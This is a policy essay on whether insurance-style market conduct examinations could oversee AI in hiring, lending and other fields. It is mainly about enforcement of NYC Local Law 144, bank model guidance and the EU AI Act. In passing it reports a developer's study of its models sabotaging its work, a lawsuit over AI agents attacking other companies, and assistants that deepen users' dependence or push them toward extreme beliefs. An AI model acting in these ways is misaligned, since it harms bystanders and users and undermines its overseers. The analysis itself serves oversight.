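For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes AI.

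These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its software is covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two companies can buy the same product and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company has no tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

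The same discretion probably makes the published results look better than the real ones. Of the 386 impact ratios in the first 13 audit reports, 96% were above 0.8. An employer with a poor result has a strong reason not to publish it, because a rejected candidate could use it in a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day.

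The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached DCWP, so the low number of complaints was not evidence that employers were treating candidates well.

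DCWP had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same documents. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. DCWP acknowledged in testimony to the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence".

### Changes since the Comptroller's review

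DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 DCWP had a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission.

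*NYC Council Introduction 919* (intro.nyc, 2026), a bill from May 2026, would create an AI oversight office with an online complaints portal inside the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The bill was still in committee in June. *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but a study won't find violations at a particular company.

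In December 2025 the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act, which creates an independent office to audit city agencies' AI before and after they start using it. The office must investigate complaints from the public and publish a directory of the tools it evaluates (CDO Magazine, *NYC Council Passes Landmark GUARD Act to Regulate Government Use of AI*, 2025). City agencies will therefore face oversight much closer to a market conduct examination than private employers do.

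### What a hiring examiner would need

More money for DCWP will have a limited effect as long as employers decide whether the law applies to them. Legislators should first require employers to report every tool that scores, ranks or rejects candidates, whatever weight they say they give the result. The regulator could then decide which tools to examine, as insurance departments do with model inventories.

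An examiner would also need the complete list of applicants, including everyone the software rejected before a recruiter saw them. *Null Compliance* found that Local Law 144 itself gives DCWP no proactive power to investigate. According to WilmerHale, the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but mainly in connection with the city's separate consumer protection law. A hiring law should explicitly give the regulator that power.

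Vendors are a bigger obstacle here than in insurance. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor has the training data or access to the model. The city has no general authority over a software company based elsewhere, but it could require employers to keep each candidate's application, score, cut-off and model version, which would be enough to measure most differences between groups. Federal rules already require employers to keep applications for about a year, but a score can be meaningless if nobody saved the model version that produced it.

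The hardest condition to meet is a standard for wrongful treatment. An examiner can compare a denied insurance claim with the policy, but an employer doesn't owe anyone a job. A rejected candidate's file may show only that the decision was foolish, which isn't unlawful unless the employer rejected her on a forbidden ground. Hiring is therefore more like underwriting than claims handling, and the examiner would rely mostly on comparisons between groups. The examiner would then need a rule for what difference is acceptable and what an employer must prove to justify it.

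DCWP also can't enforce federal employment law. It can demand an audit report that shows a large disparity, but the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has jurisdiction over the discrimination itself. An insurance department doesn't have this problem because it both collects the evidence and enforces the standard.

### How bank examiners review models

Banks already meet all five conditions. Federal examiners usually visit each bank every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have permanently assigned examiners.

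The examiners don't normally rebuild a bank's credit model. They look at whether the bank knows which models it has, has tested them properly and responds when they perform badly. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped this work since 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), divides the validation of a model into three parts:

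- *Conceptual soundness*: whether the design, data and assumptions make sense.
- *Outcomes analysis*: whether the model's predictions match what later happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: whether the model still works after customers, products or markets change.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. This is a good test of any human oversight, and an insurance examiner could apply it to the adjusters who review a claims model.

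In other ways the guidance only weakly supports an audit of AI. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Examiners can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover a language model that summarizes loan applications. KPMG reported that the regulators planned to ask for information about these systems. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which could exempt software like Cigna's PxDx.

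At the same time, the regulators withdrew the model-risk part of an examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, sent its official notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to all its examiners as well as to the banks' chief executives. Federal bank examiners therefore lost some of their written instructions on models while state insurance departments were adding questions about AI.

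The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a credit model rejects 5,000 good applicants, the bank loses some profit, but those applicants might lose their homes or businesses. The NAIC's AI forms have the same fault.

### The loans nobody made

Outcomes analysis is incomplete in lending because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

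Suppose a model predicts that 12% of applicants with short credit histories will default, when the true rate is 5%, and the bank rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. The bank makes no loans to this group, so it collects no evidence that the prediction is wrong, and the model can pass validation every year. An insurance examiner can ask an expert to reread a denied claim, but rereading a rejected loan application wouldn't help much, because it can't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

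The bank could find out by lending to 500 of these applicants chosen at random. If 25 of them defaulted, the result would rule out a true rate of 12%. The experiment would cost money, but the bank would also learn that it had been turning away good customers. An examiner could get weaker evidence for free by checking how similar people repaid other lenders.

### Fair lending after 2025

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. To detect discrimination, fair-lending examiners compare the files of applicants from one group whom the bank only just rejected with those of applicants from another group whom it only just approved. If an approved applicant was weaker than a rejected one, the bank has to explain why. Most mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race and report it to the government, so mortgage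 examiners have less need to estimate race from names and addresses, as insurance regulators do.

Federal regulators have since stopped looking for disparate impact, which is discrimination in a policy's effects, whether or not it was intended. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority, in employment as well as credit. That July the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop checking for it, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the main credit discrimination rule. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and states can enforce their own laws. But a federal examiner is now unlikely to object to a credit model that never uses race and still rejects far more Black applicants than their repayment records would justify.

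Lending shows a risk in copying the insurance method. The licence, records and regular visits all continued through 2025, but a policy change removed much of what examiners were supposed to look for. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing the test for unlawful outcomes into the statute.

### General-purpose assistants and agents

If a bank uses a general-purpose model to rank loan applicants, the bank is the deployer and its regulator can examine the bank. Regulators can therefore apply the insurance method to many uses of general-purpose AI without any authority over the developer. The method is much less useful when a developer sells an assistant directly to the public for tasks such as writing letters or comparing mortgages, because the developer doesn't usually make decisions about its users.

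US oversight of AI developers is mostly voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test major models before release. In autumn 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that endorsed outside auditors and safety precautions (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The accord is nonbinding, although Trump called it "morally binding". Unlike an examination of past conduct, testing before release can find a dangerous ability while the developer still has time to fix it.

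In November 2026 officials from the president's AI task force urged agencies to limit their use of regulatory penalties over cyber incidents for at least 12 months, hoping that companies would report more of them. A month earlier the same task force had warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face consequences. Insurance regulators faced a similar choice when they tested their AI forms, and some promised not to use the answers for enforcement. Leniency may bring in more reports, but it still relies on companies choosing to report, whereas a market conduct examiner can look for incidents that a company left out.

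Developers also publish reports on the risks of their own models, and some invite outsiders to review the reports. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and the evaluation group METR reviewed the company's reasoning. Such reports cover dangers that no sample of customer files would reveal. However, the developer writes the report, and outsiders can review it only if the developer agrees.

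### The European Union's post-market monitoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, supplies several of the missing conditions by law. It classifies some uses as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, evaluates people's creditworthiness, or assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. The provider must monitor such a system throughout its life, and the deployer must also monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public authorities can demand documents and, under certain conditions, source code.

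This is more than Local Law 144 offers, because the authority can ask for records that the company would rather not publish. Keeping records for six months is not enough for an examination that begins a year or more after the decision, though banks and insurers may have to keep them longer under financial law. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a general test for unfair outcomes.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Companies and regulators therefore had little experience with these rules by the end of 2026.

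Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list, and neither is claims handling. The high-risk duties would not apply to a model like the one that judged the homeowner's burst pipe, even though a wrong denial could cost her more than a slightly high life insurance premium. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, addressed such uses in an August 2025 opinion. Like the NAIC's Model Bulletin, the opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and calls for controls that match the risk, covering data quality, record-keeping, fairness, explanations and human oversight. National supervisors still have to check what happens to customers.

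The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can demand information from developers and evaluate the models itself. That power is closer to an examiner's than anything in the US accord. But it applies to the model and its developer, so someone would still need to examine how a particular hospital or employer uses the model.

### Harms that leave no customer file

Examiners work backwards from a record of how a company treated someone, but some of the harms that AI can cause never produce such a record.

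If an agent harms someone who isn't a customer, a sample of customers' files might contain nothing unusual. California has sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on other firms, according to an Insurance Journal headline accompanying *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules* (Schroeder, 2026). The useful evidence in such a case would be the agent's log of actions and the victim's own security records.

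When an assistant gives bad advice, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not of what the user did next. If the assistant tells a man that his chest pain is harmless, for example, the developer won't know whether he went to hospital. Other harms build up over many conversations, as when an assistant slowly makes a user more dependent on it or pushes her towards an extreme belief. Each conversation could look acceptable to an examiner, who would see the harm only by following one user for months.

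Random sampling also tends to miss very rare harms. If an assistant handles 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of a million, it endangers 100 people daily, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of including none of those cases. Software could search every conversation, but conversations with an assistant can be far more intimate than an insurance file, and people have good reason to object if a government examiner can read them. A developer could avoid most of this problem by running the search itself and letting an examiner test it with planted conversations.

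The method is even less suited to a single catastrophic event, because there are no past cases to learn from. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, a low average error rate would not offset the harm. Testing before release, security controls and limits on what the system can do matter much more here than any later examination.

### The case for copying the method

Hiring provides the strongest argument for using the method outside insurance, because Local Law 144 failed mostly where an insurance examination is strong. Employers decided whether the law covered them, auditors worked with the data they received, and the regulator read the published summaries. An insurance examiner would have demanded the inventory and the full list of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend some of the same repairs, including collecting audits centrally, standardizing their format and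 preserving old ones. They had found employers and auditors erasing earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address.

Many deployers of AI already hold a state licence. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's consumer agency and used to run the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told a conference in November 2026 that "there is no AI exception" to state licensing rules for everyone from doctors to bankers. Schroeder reported that he also said it is hard to know without enforcement whether companies regulate themselves adequately. Chopra wasn't discussing market conduct examinations, but his argument supports a practical way to extend them beyond insurance. A state could add AI questions and record-keeping duties to the inspections that hospitals or lenders already face, without setting up a new AI regulator.

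Consumer law may also supply some of the missing standards. New York's city council has passed a ban on personalized pricing, a practice related to the price optimization that many insurance departments prohibit. A bill from November 2026 would let the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection act more quickly against unconscionable practices, including a "gross disparity between the value received by a consumer and the price paid". The phrase is vague, but insurance regulators have for decades turned equally vague words into tests they can apply to particular files.

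### The case against

The most serious objection is that an examination's results depend on law that other industries don't have. California's examiners could cite State Farm for an unexplained 15% deduction because a state regulation required the company to justify depreciation. If a hiring examiner finds a rejected application with no recorded reason, she may have no rule to cite. She could end up checking whether the employer has an AI policy instead, which is easy to do, but she would learn little from it about the applicants the employer rejected.

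In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), which addressed a package of AI bills in New York City, Jeff Tomkowitz of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, similarly argued that regulators should set clear, objective standards before they enforce anything. He also asked the council not to duplicate existing oversight and warned that local rules could conflict with state and federal ones. One of the bills would require outside validation before anyone could sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz wanted it to require risk assessment and documentation instead, and only for high-risk uses.

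He is right about the order of work, because a company can't be expected to meet a standard nobody has written. But documentation alone would repeat the weakness of Local Law 144. His objection to approval before sale also doesn't apply to an examination of decisions a company has already made. He also wasn't writing about insurance examinations, which rely on one regulator per state and would cause less duplication if existing supervisors carried them out.

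Scale is a harder problem. In 2020 the states had about one market conduct examiner for every 29 insurers. The United States has about six million firms with employees, so the same ratio would require more than 200,000 examiners for hiring alone. Covering only the roughly 20,000 firms with at least 500 employees would require about 700. That is affordable, but more than three times as many conduct examiners as all the insurance departments employed. A hiring regulator could reduce the work by examining the few vendors whose tools thousands of employers share, if a legislature gave it authority over them.
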